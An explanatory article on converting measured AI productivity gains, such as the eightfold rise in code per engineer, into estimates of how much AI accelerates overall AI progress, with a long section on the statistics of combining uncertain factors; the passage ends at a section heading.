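# Multiplying uncertain factors when estimating AI research speedups

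## What a research speedup estimate measures

A research speedup estimate measures how much faster artificial intelligence (AI) improves because its developers use AI in their work. Companies that train large language models now use those models for much of their own engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of its new code by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It is harder to find out how much sooner better models arrive as a result, because nobody can observe the same company doing the same year's research without AI. Researchers therefore measure something easier to observe, such as lines of code or hours saved, and convert it in steps into a rate of progress.

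That rate is of interest because of a possible feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, and the research produces better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that such a loop could compress years of advances into months or less. They focus on software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They also want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated AI research.

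### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that pairs levels of AI capability with safety measures, ties precautions to a speedup figure. Under the version in force since July 2026, the company will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will do the same if it observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration", defined as "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The baseline is progress without significant AI help, and the doubling has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend, if it continued, would probably bring further acceleration.

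Anthropic thinks a developer that crosses that threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious insiders could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic's own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats.

"Double the rate" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old pace. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 81-fold, since two ordinary years multiply to 9 × 9. Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Readers of the February 2026 edition had pointed out that its wording allowed either meaning, and Anthropic rewrote it in April to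 rule out the productivity reading.

The July version also specified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress held steady or slowed, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. A speedup estimate that compares the real world with an imagined one without AI can therefore exceed 2x even if progress has not met the threshold.

Whether Anthropic's models meet the threshold has turned out to be a close judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they had plausibly crossed it by mid-July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's recent pace was about twice that of the year before. On November 9 Anthropic judged that its newest release, Claude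 Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met in a securities filing, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based that decision on the models it expected to build.

### What "4x" can mean

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, a figure that came from a staff survey. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what had quadrupled. Greenblatt distinguishes four things that people call uplift. For a team of ten, "4x" comes out differently under each:

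| Measure | What it compares with today's AI-assisted work | "4x" for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Labor uplift (also "serial labor acceleration") | The same staff, faster at everything, with no AI | Ten people who each fit four hours of work into every hour, meetings and thinking included |
| Parallel labor uplift | More staff of similar skill and knowledge, with no AI | Forty people at normal speed |
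| Speedup on the current work | Last week's exact work, redone with no AI | Last week's work would have taken four weeks |
| Share of work done by AI | The human part of the output alone | AI wrote three lines of code in every four |

Forty people get less research done than ten people working at four times the speed, because they have to divide the problem, brief one another and wait for one another's results, and some duplicate work. If forty people did only twice as much useful research as ten, a parallel uplift of 4x would equal a labor uplift of 2x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a labor uplift of 10x to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Cotra doubts that any number of new hires could have sped up Anthropic's research that much.

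The speedup on the current work is also inflated because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose one member of the team works a 40-hour week, with 30 hours on core research that would have taken 60 without AI and ten on dashboards and clean-up scripts that would have taken 100. The week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the speedup is 4x. But without AI, nobody would have built the dashboards or scripts. The core research would have taken 60 hours unaided, so the labor uplift over the 40-hour week is 1.5x plus whatever the dashboards and scripts are worth.

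Measurements of this kind can range widely. METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x from 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff using a coding agent in January 2026. An AI judge guessed how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The result covers tasks that people had chosen to do with AI, and time spent thinking hard away from the coding agent doesn't appear in the transcripts.

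The share of work done by AI is easy to collect but hard to convert into a speedup. If AI wrote three of every four lines, total output is four times the human part, but the labor uplift is 1x if the engineer spends as long checking AI's lines as it would have taken to write them. By the same arithmetic, a 90% share makes total output ten times the human part, but Greenblatt cautions that, depending on how the work is counted, this can be far less useful than a 10x labor uplift. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) accordingly proposes tracking the extent of automation and the pace of AI progress with different sets of metrics.

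Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess for Anthropic's labor uplift that April was about 1.55x. If it had been 4x, Greenblatt's median forecast for the full automation of coding would have dropped from four years away to 1.3 years away.

### From code to overall progress

Most measurements start with code, and labor uplift has to be estimated from them. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that the increase would imply a labor uplift of about 2.8x if researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and AI had helped with nothing else. If AI code is wordier than human code, as an earlier METR trial tentatively suggested, the figure could fall to around 2x.

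The software research speedup is how many times faster algorithms and training methods improve than they would without AI help. It will usually be smaller than the labor uplift, because testing ideas takes computing power, and speeding up staff does not provide more of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that progress is also slowed because easy discoveries run out, some tasks are hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more.

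AI also improves because companies train it on more hardware. Effective compute combines both sources of improvement by multiplying the training compute a company uses by the efficiency gains from better software. Cotra notes that Anthropic has sometimes called those gains "compute multipliers". A method that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute is a multiplier of 3, and a company that adopts it while tripling its training compute raises its effective compute ninefold. The overall progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, counting both better software and more training compute.

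Anthropic's 81-fold year shows how much the software and overall speedups can differ. If AI doesn't increase the supply of chips, training compute still triples, and software has to provide the remaining factor of 27. Software triples in an ordinary year, so a factor of 27 is three years of software progress in one. In this case, an overall progress speedup of 2x requires a software research speedup of 3x, and the labor uplift behind that would have to be larger still.

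A speedup estimate can easily stop one conversion too early, at software research instead of overall progress. Kwa uses Greenblatt's guess for how labor turns into research progress, but places Anthropic's doubling at a labor uplift of about 3.5x, while Greenblatt's figure in the Redwood Research essay is about 5.3x. Kwa's figure is the uplift needed to double the speed of software research. Greenblatt's is the uplift needed to double overall progress, and it is higher entirely because the part of that progress that comes from extra training compute has not sped up.

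### Medians, ranges and error factors

All of these quantities are uncertain, and describing that uncertainty requires a few statistical terms. The median is the value with half the possibilities below it and half above, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five engineers estimate their own speedup at 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 8x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.1x, because the 8x estimate raises the average. Anthropic's surveys have shown the same pattern. A forum post by wunan cites one of the company's model reports, in which heavy users' estimates of their uplift had a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x.

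A percentile generalizes the median. The 5th percentile is the value that 5% of the possibilities lie below, and the 95th is the value that 95% lie below. The 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

People tend to be unsure of a speedup by a factor. They will say "3x, give or take a factor of two", which means anything from 1.5x to 6x, and the upper end is twice as far from 3 as the lower end. The usual description of such a quantity is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If that bell curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

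$$\text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{95th percentile} = e^{\mu + 1.645\sigma}.$$

The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median, which equals $e^{1.645\sigma}$. Multiplying the median by the error factor gives the top of the 90% range, and dividing by it gives the bottom.

A labor uplift estimate with a median of 3x and an error factor of 2 forms a symmetrical bell curve on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so 0.75, 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 are evenly spaced. The curve peaks at 3. There is a 5% chance that the uplift is below 1.5 and a 5% chance that it is above 6. The chance that it is below 0.75 is about one in 2,000, as is the chance that it is above 12. On an ordinary scale, where 1, 2, 3 and 4 are evenly spaced, the same distribution is compressed on the left and has a long tail on the right. Its peak is at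 about 2.5, its median is still 3, and its mean is 3.3. With an error factor of 10, the median would still be 3, but the mean would be close to 8.

A published interval is easy to convert to a median and an error factor. For example, the hint that AI code is wordy came from ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial. Kwa quotes a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines added on tasks where they could use AI. If we treat this as a lognormal, the median is about 1.8 and the error factor is about 1.4.

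Estimates of overall progress seldom carry such ranges through every step. More often, someone picks a point estimate, a single best guess, for each step and combines them into one answer. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

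Suppose 1.97 were the median of a lognormal distribution with an error factor of only 1.3, giving a 90% range of about 1.5 to 2.6. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be 46%. A board told "not yet" may well decide differently from one told "almost an even chance", though the estimate is the same. An error factor of 1.3 would also be narrow for a single step, and a figure for overall progress depends on several steps. How much is lost when each factor in such a chain is replaced by its best guess, and when is the loss large enough to change a decision?

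## Writing down the chain of factors

The effect of an error in one factor depends partly on how the factors combine. If someone overestimates a factor by 50% and multiplies by it, the result is 50% too high. If the formula first raises the factor to the power 0.55, the result is only 25% too high. If a later step averages the result with a quantity that the mistake doesn't affect, the error shrinks further.

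Doubling a factor while holding everything else fixed shows how it enters the estimate. Training compute multiplies, because doubling it doubles effective compute regardless of software quality. A factor enters as a power if every doubling raises the answer by the same percentage but doesn't double it. For example, if doubling the speed at which staff work raises research output by 46%, and doubling it again raises output by another 46%, the power is 0.55. Contributions add if the size of each doesn't depend on the others. For example, better algorithms might bring a company two doublings of effective compute in a year, whether or not it also buys more chips.

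### Greenblatt's chain

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research gets from labor uplift to overall progress in two steps. The first starts from a case that is easy to judge. If staff worked X times faster and also had X times as much computing power for experiments, software research would go X times faster. The exponents on labor and compute therefore have to sum to 1, and Greenblatt's guess is 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute:

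$$\text{software research speedup} = (\text{labor uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute ratio})^{0.45}$$

A production function is a formula that calculates output from inputs. This one is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which every input has a fixed exponent. AI makes staff faster but doesn't supply chips, so the compute ratio is 1 and the compute term drops out. That leaves the labor uplift raised to the power 0.55, the labor exponent.

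The formula holds compute fixed only to isolate the contribution of AI assistance; in practice, compute grows. Kwa estimates that tripling compute every year would by itself raise research input by about 1.6x a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labor uplift reached 3.5x, Kwa calculates that software research would go 5.1x faster, with AI assistance accounting for a factor of only 2.

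The formula describes the pace at one moment, so it doesn't account for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Greenblatt endorses it only for changes in labor and compute of less than about 30x.

The second step brings in training compute. Effective compute is a product, but the speeds of its two parts add, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum:

$$\log(\text{effective compute}) = \log(\text{training compute}) + \log(\text{software efficiency})$$

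Greenblatt guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from software and one third from larger training runs. Suppose that in a year without AI help, effective compute doubles three times, twice because of software and once because of training compute. With a labor uplift of 4x, software research goes 4^0.55 = 2.14x faster, so software brings 4.29 doublings instead of two. Training compute still brings one. The total is 5.29 doublings instead of three, which is 1.76x the old pace. (Greenblatt rounds this to 1.75x.) As a formula:

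$$\text{overall progress speedup} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{labor uplift})^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

This step is easy to get wrong. Multiplying 2.14 by two thirds gives 1.43x, which would be right only if training compute had stopped growing. Raising 2.14 to the power of two thirds gives 1.66x, which is wrong because the two speeds don't multiply.

Greenblatt is unsure of the labor exponent and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. They lead to quite different conclusions:

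| Labor exponent | Software research speedup at 4x labor uplift | Overall progress speedup at 4x labor uplift | Labor uplift needed for a 2x overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

The last column comes from working backward through the chain. For overall progress to double, two thirds of the software speedup plus one third must equal 2, so the software speedup must be 2.5x. The labor uplift must then be 2.5 raised to the power 1/0.55, or 5.3x. Cotra also works backward, but starts from measured progress instead of a target.

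The choice of exponent matters much more when working backward. Going forward from 4x, the highest answer is 1.6 times the lowest. Going backward from 2x, it is almost six times the lowest, because the calculation raises a number to a power above 1. A company with a labor uplift of 4x has already doubled its progress if the exponent is 0.7, but has less than a fifth of the uplift it needs if the exponent is 0.3.

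The software share also matters, though less. In Anthropic's ninefold year, software accounts for half of progress, so doubling overall progress takes a 3x speedup in software research. With an exponent of 0.55, that speedup requires a labor uplift of 7.4x instead of 5.3x.

### Bottlenecks

In a Cobb-Douglas formula, enough extra labor can always make up for missing compute. For example, a tenfold software speedup on the same chips would take a labor uplift of about 66x. This substitution may not hold for very fast staff. If every promising idea needs a large test run and the chips are already busy, people who think faster will just spend longer waiting for results.

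The opposite extreme is a strict bottleneck, which computer scientists describe with Amdahl's law. The parts of a job that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once staff were producing more code. Suppose a ten-hour job always requires five hours of coding and five hours of other work. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the job takes 5.6 hours, a speedup of 1.78x. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2x.

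Economists cover the ground between these extremes with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For labor uplift $L$ and experiment compute ratio $K$, it is

$$\text{software research speedup} = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on labor, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At $\sigma = 0$ there is a strict bottleneck, at $\sigma = 1$ the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and above 1 the inputs replace each other easily.

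The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case with equal weights and $\rho = -0.2$, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.83. With compute fixed, adding labor keeps raising the software research speedup, but only toward a ceiling of 32x. At a labor uplift of 4x, the CES formula gives a speedup of 1.91x, while Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents gives 2x. At a labor uplift of 1,000x, CES gives about 10x and Cobb-Douglas about 32x. Evidence from companies with a labor uplift of a few times could hardly distinguish the two formulas, but the difference would matter a great deal for a company with a vast workforce of AI researchers.

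A tighter bottleneck could make it impossible to double overall progress. If $\rho$ were −1, the software speedup could never exceed 2x, no matter how large the labor uplift. With Greenblatt's shares, that would limit overall progress to 1.67x.

Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES function with a strong bottleneck. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a model that forecasts the automation of AI research, further improvements in coding matter less as experiment compute runs short. A co-author adds that a company with abundant labor could switch to research that needs less compute. This would loosen the bottleneck, but the model leaves it out.

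### From eight times the code to labor uplift

Greenblatt's chain begins with labor uplift, which Kwa estimates from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person. Kwa assumes that AI has sped up only coding, and that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. That share is roughly the median of the values that people told Kwa were reasonable.

With a Cobb-Douglas formula for code and other work, the labor uplift is 8^0.5 = 2.83x. Kwa applies Greenblatt's labor exponent to this and gets a software research speedup of 1.77x. Greenblatt's second step, which Kwa doesn't apply, would give an overall progress speedup of 1.51x. If the coding share were 40% instead of 50%, the labor uplift would be 2.3x, and at 60% it would be 3.5x.

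One might expect the answer to depend just as much on how well code substitutes for other work. A researcher with ten times the code may still have only one good idea a week. Kwa finds that it hardly matters, as long as researchers divide their time so as to make the most progress:

| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
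|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The total amount of code is the amount written per hour times the hours spent coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with faster tools will spend less time coding and more time on the work that is slowing them down. AI must then have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times the code in less time, and such a large gain frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a much smaller gain per hour explains the same output. Extra code is worth more in that case, which makes up for the smaller gain.

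The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck. Kwa shows that for code output $M$ and coding share $\beta$, a small change in $\sigma$ away from 1 changes the labor uplift $U$ by

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1).$$

The bracket is zero when $M = e^2$, or about 7.4, which is close to the observed figure of 8. At $M = 8$, raising $\sigma$ by one changes the uplift by about 2%. If the true increase in code were 4.4x, the change would be closer to 10%, which is still modest.

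The estimated labor uplift would depend far more on $\sigma$ if the measured quantity were the speedup per hour. If AI made each hour of coding eight times as productive, the same model would give a labor uplift of 2.2x for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 4.5x for $\sigma = 2$. Kwa therefore recommends measuring total code output, since it also reflects how much of their time people think they should spend coding.

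Kwa also uses the output figure to argue against a strict bottleneck between coding and other research work. If other work had taken half the time and had been a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would at most have doubled their code, because any more would have been useless. But people don't always allocate their time sensibly. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, and Kwa concedes that coding with AI may be more fun. An eightfold rise in code could mean that more code is valuable, or that staff are writing much code that does little for research.

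The stability in the table applies only to the trade-off between code and a researcher's other work. It doesn't narrow the range for Greenblatt's labor exponent, which depends on the trade-off between labor and compute.

### When more code is worth less

So far, the estimate has counted each new line of code as much as an old one. Kwa first relaxes this assumption by supposing that AI helps less with high-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code, the observed output would fit speedups of about 23x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, and the labor uplift would be 2.49x. Across the splits Kwa considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x.

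Wordier code lowers the estimate further. Dividing 8 by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure for wordiness, leaves 4.4 times as much real code. That implies a labor uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x after accounting for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output has since risen to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, but the newer models aren't much wordier.

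Some of the new code also does jobs that were hardly worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a project's task dependencies and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. AI speeds up most METR staff by less than 25x on these jobs, so if they choose their tasks sensibly, the work must be at least a twenty-fifth as valuable as the core code they would otherwise write by hand.

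Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis, would discount the code more heavily. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's formula then gives a labor uplift of 1.6x, and Greenblatt's constants give a software research speedup of 1.3x and an overall progress speedup of 1.2x. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

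On the other hand, if AI made researchers' other work just 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, which would mean roughly 1.4x for overall progress using Greenblatt's constants. The estimate would fall below 2x only with a large discount for wordy, low-value or pointless code, which Kwa thinks is unlikely. Rush's discounts are large, but the 1.5x discount for wordiness is below Kwa's own central figure. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the code is nearly worthless, which a sample of Anthropic's code could largely settle.

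### What uplift would double progress?

Published answers to this question differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Source | Uplift needed | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5x | Software research |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | About 5.3x | Overall progress |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8x | Overall progress |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40x, by implication | Overall progress |

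The 40x comes from the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. In its staff survey, Anthropic observed an uplift with a geometric mean of about 4x. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x.

The 3.5x and 5.3x figures differ only because they are defined differently, since Kwa's is for doubling software research alone. A labor uplift of 3.5x would make overall progress 1.67x as fast as without AI.

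The gap between 5.3x and 8x comes from different assumptions, since both answers concern labor uplift and overall progress. Greenblatt describes the shorter chain as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with somewhat different constants. Small changes to the assumptions can produce a gap of this size. Lowering the software share from two thirds to one half raises 5.3x to 7.4x. Keeping the share at two thirds but using the CES function with equal weights and $\rho = -0.2$ gives 7.7x.

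The remaining step, from 8x to 40x, is the largest, and it could be either. Greenblatt is very skeptical that a labor uplift of 40x would only double progress. Greenblatt's constants imply that such an uplift would make overall progress about 5.4x as fast, although 40x is outside the range where Greenblatt vouches for the formula. But reaching 40x doesn't require outlandish assumptions. With Greenblatt's low exponent of 0.3 and the software share of one half from Anthropic's ninefold example, doubling overall progress takes a labor uplift of 39x. Anthropic says it used an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, but the system card doesn't give the value.

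A difference in definition could also explain the step, because a survey answer of 4x may not mean a labor uplift of 4x. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times the output with AI on projects they would have worked on anyway, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. If staff always overstated their uplift by the ratio of that 4x to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x, a survey answer of 40x would correspond to a labor uplift of about 15x, well above Greenblatt's 5.3x. If the overstatement grew with the uplift, so that a tenfold rise in the survey answer meant only about a twofold rise in labor uplift, 40x would correspond to about 3.2x, which is below Greenblatt's figure. Greenblatt does not dispute the 40x if it refers only to what the survey would show.

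The highest answer is about 11 times the lowest. A factor of 1.5 comes from differences in definition, another 1.5 from differences in assumptions, and the remaining factor of 5 from a mixture of both that nobody outside Anthropic can separate.

It is also easy to put the wrong kind of uplift into the formula. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the median case has a coding uplift of 32x by the time AI can fully automate coding. Daniel, a co-author, puts today's coding uplift at 2x. Both figures cover only coding, so they need a conversion like Kwa's before anyone compares them with the 5.3x or the 8x.

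Greenblatt has asked Anthropic to publish its model, even informally, or to let outsiders review it privately. Greenblatt also wants to know the survey's exact question and how long people spent answering it, and would give more weight to answers from staff who understand the different kinds of uplift than to those from a representative sample.

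## What a product of best guesses leaves out

Kwa sets the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI at 50% for simplicity, but has "substantial uncertainty" about it and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 is a similar guess. Whether combining such guesses gives a good overall best guess depends on what kind of best guess each one is and on the formula that combines them.

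Suppose an estimate multiplies five factors, each with a best guess of 1.5x and an error factor of 2, which gives a 90% range of 0.75x to 3x. The factors are independent, meaning that learning the true value of one would not change our estimates of the others. (Factors that share an error behave differently.) The product of the five best guesses is 1.5^5, or about 7.6x.

### Medians, means and most likely values

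If the five factors are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1.5x, then their product has a median of 7.6x. The logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve centered on ln 1.5. The logarithm of the product is the sum of these logarithms, so it follows a bell curve centered on 5 × ln 1.5, which is ln 7.6. The product is therefore equally likely to fall above or below 7.6x.

Means multiply too, and for independent factors this holds whatever the shape of their distributions. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, give the general identity for two factors:

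$$E(xy) = E(x)\,E(y) + C(x,y)$$

Here $E$ is the mean and $C$ is the covariance, which measures how much $x$ and $y$ vary together and is zero if they are independent. In the example, each factor has a mean of 1.64x and the product has a mean of 11.8x. Each factor's mean is only 9% above its median, but the gap grows to 56% when the five factors are multiplied.

The most likely value of a lognormal, its mode, is below its median. Each of the five factors has a mode of 1.26x, and multiplying these modes gives 3.1x. This is below both the median and the mean of the product, and there is an 83% chance that the true product is higher.

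With other distributions, multiplying medians can be as misleading as multiplying modes. Suppose two independent factors each have a 60% chance of being 1x and a 40% chance of being 4x. Each factor's median and mode are 1x, so multiplying either gives 1x. The actual product has a 36% chance of being 1x, a 48% chance of being 4x, and a 16% chance of being 16x, so its median and mode are both 4x. Multiplying the means does give the mean of the product, which is 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84x.

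Forecasters who write scenarios face the same problem. Eli Lifland co-wrote the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he says that listing the most likely thing at each point could give a "degenerate" story with too few surprises. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for every month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more such events. The scenario's date also depended on whether the best guess was the most likely year or the median. The team considered 2027 close to the most likely year for AI to automate basically all human work, but by publication the lead author's median had moved later.

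Published estimates often don't specify whether they are means, medians or modes. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, show how much this can matter in aerospace engineering. They start from a contractor's figure of 50 failures per million hours and assume an error factor of 9. The median failure rate is then about 20 if 50 is the mean, and about 298 if 50 is the mode. In their hypothetical choice between two designs, which design has the lower estimated risk depends on how the analyst interprets the figure. They recommend treating an unlabeled figure as the median.

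The same ambiguity in the five-factor example changes the answer almost fourfold:

| If each "1.5x" is a | Median of the product | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.9x | 7.6x |
| Median | 7.6x | 11.8x |
| Mode | 18.5x | 28.8x |

### How the ranges combine

The variance of a quantity is its standard deviation squared, and the variances of independent quantities add. Since multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, it is the variances of the logarithms that add:

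$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$$

Since $\sigma$ is the logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645, error factors follow the same rule:

$$\ln EF_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{(\ln EF_1)^2 + \dots + (\ln EF_n)^2}$$

If all $n$ error factors equal $EF$, the square root becomes $\sqrt{n}\,\ln EF$, and the total error factor is $EF^{\sqrt{n}}$. For the five factors, this is $2^{2.236}$, or 4.7, so the 90% range of the product runs from 1.6x to 36x. The rule is exact for lognormal factors. For other distributions, the variances of the logarithms still add, and the product of many independent factors tends toward a lognormal.

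Multiplying all five low ends for a pessimistic case and all five high ends for an optimistic one gives a range that is far too wide: 0.24x to 243x, a factor of 32 each way. Independent errors partly cancel, because some factors will turn out high while others turn out low. The chance that all five are above their high ends is about one in 3 million. The product could also exceed 243x in other ways, such as two factors being enormous, but the total chance of exceeding 243x is still only about one in 8,500.

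| Number of factors, each with an error factor of 2 | Error factor of the product | Multiplying all the high ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1,024 |

Risk analysts have long known about this mistake. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how cautious estimates of several inputs combine into a far more cautious result than anyone intended. In the five-factor example, entering the 95th percentile for every factor gives roughly the 99.99th percentile of the product. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticizes the US Environmental Protection Agency on these grounds. The agency wanted no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed at a cleaned-up toxic site to face a cancer risk above its goal, but its guidance prescribed exposure assumptions that distorted that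 criterion.

The size of the mistake varies a lot. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) measures it by dividing the product of the high-end inputs by the true high end of the product. For the five factors, this ratio is 243 to 36, or 6.8. Cullen also reworked five published risk analyses and found that compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. The mistake is small if one factor has most of the uncertainty. With one error factor of 10 and four of 1.1, multiplying the high ends gives a factor of 14.6, not much above the correct 10.1.

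There is also an exact formula for the variance of the product itself, without logarithms. Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, derives it for any number of independent factors. If factor $i$ has mean $X_i$ and variance $V_i$, let $G_i = V_i / X_i^2$, its squared relative error. Then

$$V\left(\prod x_i\right) = \prod X_i^2 \left[\prod (1 + G_i) - 1\right].$$

This follows from the rule for means. The mean of $x_i^2$ is $X_i^2(1 + G_i)$, and because the factors are independent, multiplying these means gives the mean of the squared product. Subtracting the square of the product's mean gives the variance.

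A common shortcut is to add the $G_i$ and skip the multiplication, which works well if the relative errors are small. Here each $G_i$ is 0.19, and the shortcut gives a standard deviation of 11.7x, while Goodman's formula gives 14.2x. Either figure is awkward to report, because 11.8x "plus or minus 14.2x" seems to allow negative speedups. The error factor describes such a lopsided distribution better.

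### Averages after a nonlinear step

Suppose a project would take ten years without AI, and the speedup from AI is equally likely to be 1x or 4x. The project will then take either ten years or two and a half, an average of 6.25 years. Dividing ten years by the mean speedup of 2.5x gives only four years.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If a function $f$ is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward, then

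$$E[f(X)] \ge f(E[X]).$$

The time required is ten years divided by the speedup, so it is a convex function of the speedup. Going from 1x to 2x saves five years, but going from 3x to 4x saves only ten months. A speedup below the estimate therefore adds more time than one equally far above it saves.

The error grows quickly with the width of the range. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a forum post comparing point estimates with ranges, calculates the error for division by a lognormal quantity. If the top of the 90% range is 1.2 times the bottom, dividing by the mean makes the average result 0.3% too low. The result is 4.3% too low if the top is twice the bottom, and 39% too low if it is ten times the bottom. The five-factor product has a much wider range than any of these. Dividing ten years by its mean of 11.8x gives ten months, while the true average is about two years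 and one month.

The inequality reverses for a function whose graph bends downward. *Performance in a variable world*, a biology paper, calls this the "fallacy of the average". In its example, an animal whose body is at 21°C at night and 31°C by day performs worse on average than it would at a constant 26°C.

Raising labor uplift to the power 0.55 also gives a curve that bends downward, though only gently. If the labor uplift is equally likely to be 1x or 4x, the mean software research speedup is 1.57x. Applying the exponent to the mean uplift of 2.5x gives 1.66x, which is 5% too high.

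Medians avoid this problem. If the output of a step always rises as the input rises, or always falls, the median input gives the median output. The median speedup from the five-factor product is 7.6, so the median time for the ten-year project is 10 / 7.6 years, or about 16 months. To find the average time, an analyst has to calculate the time for each possible speedup and average the results.

### When the exponent is uncertain

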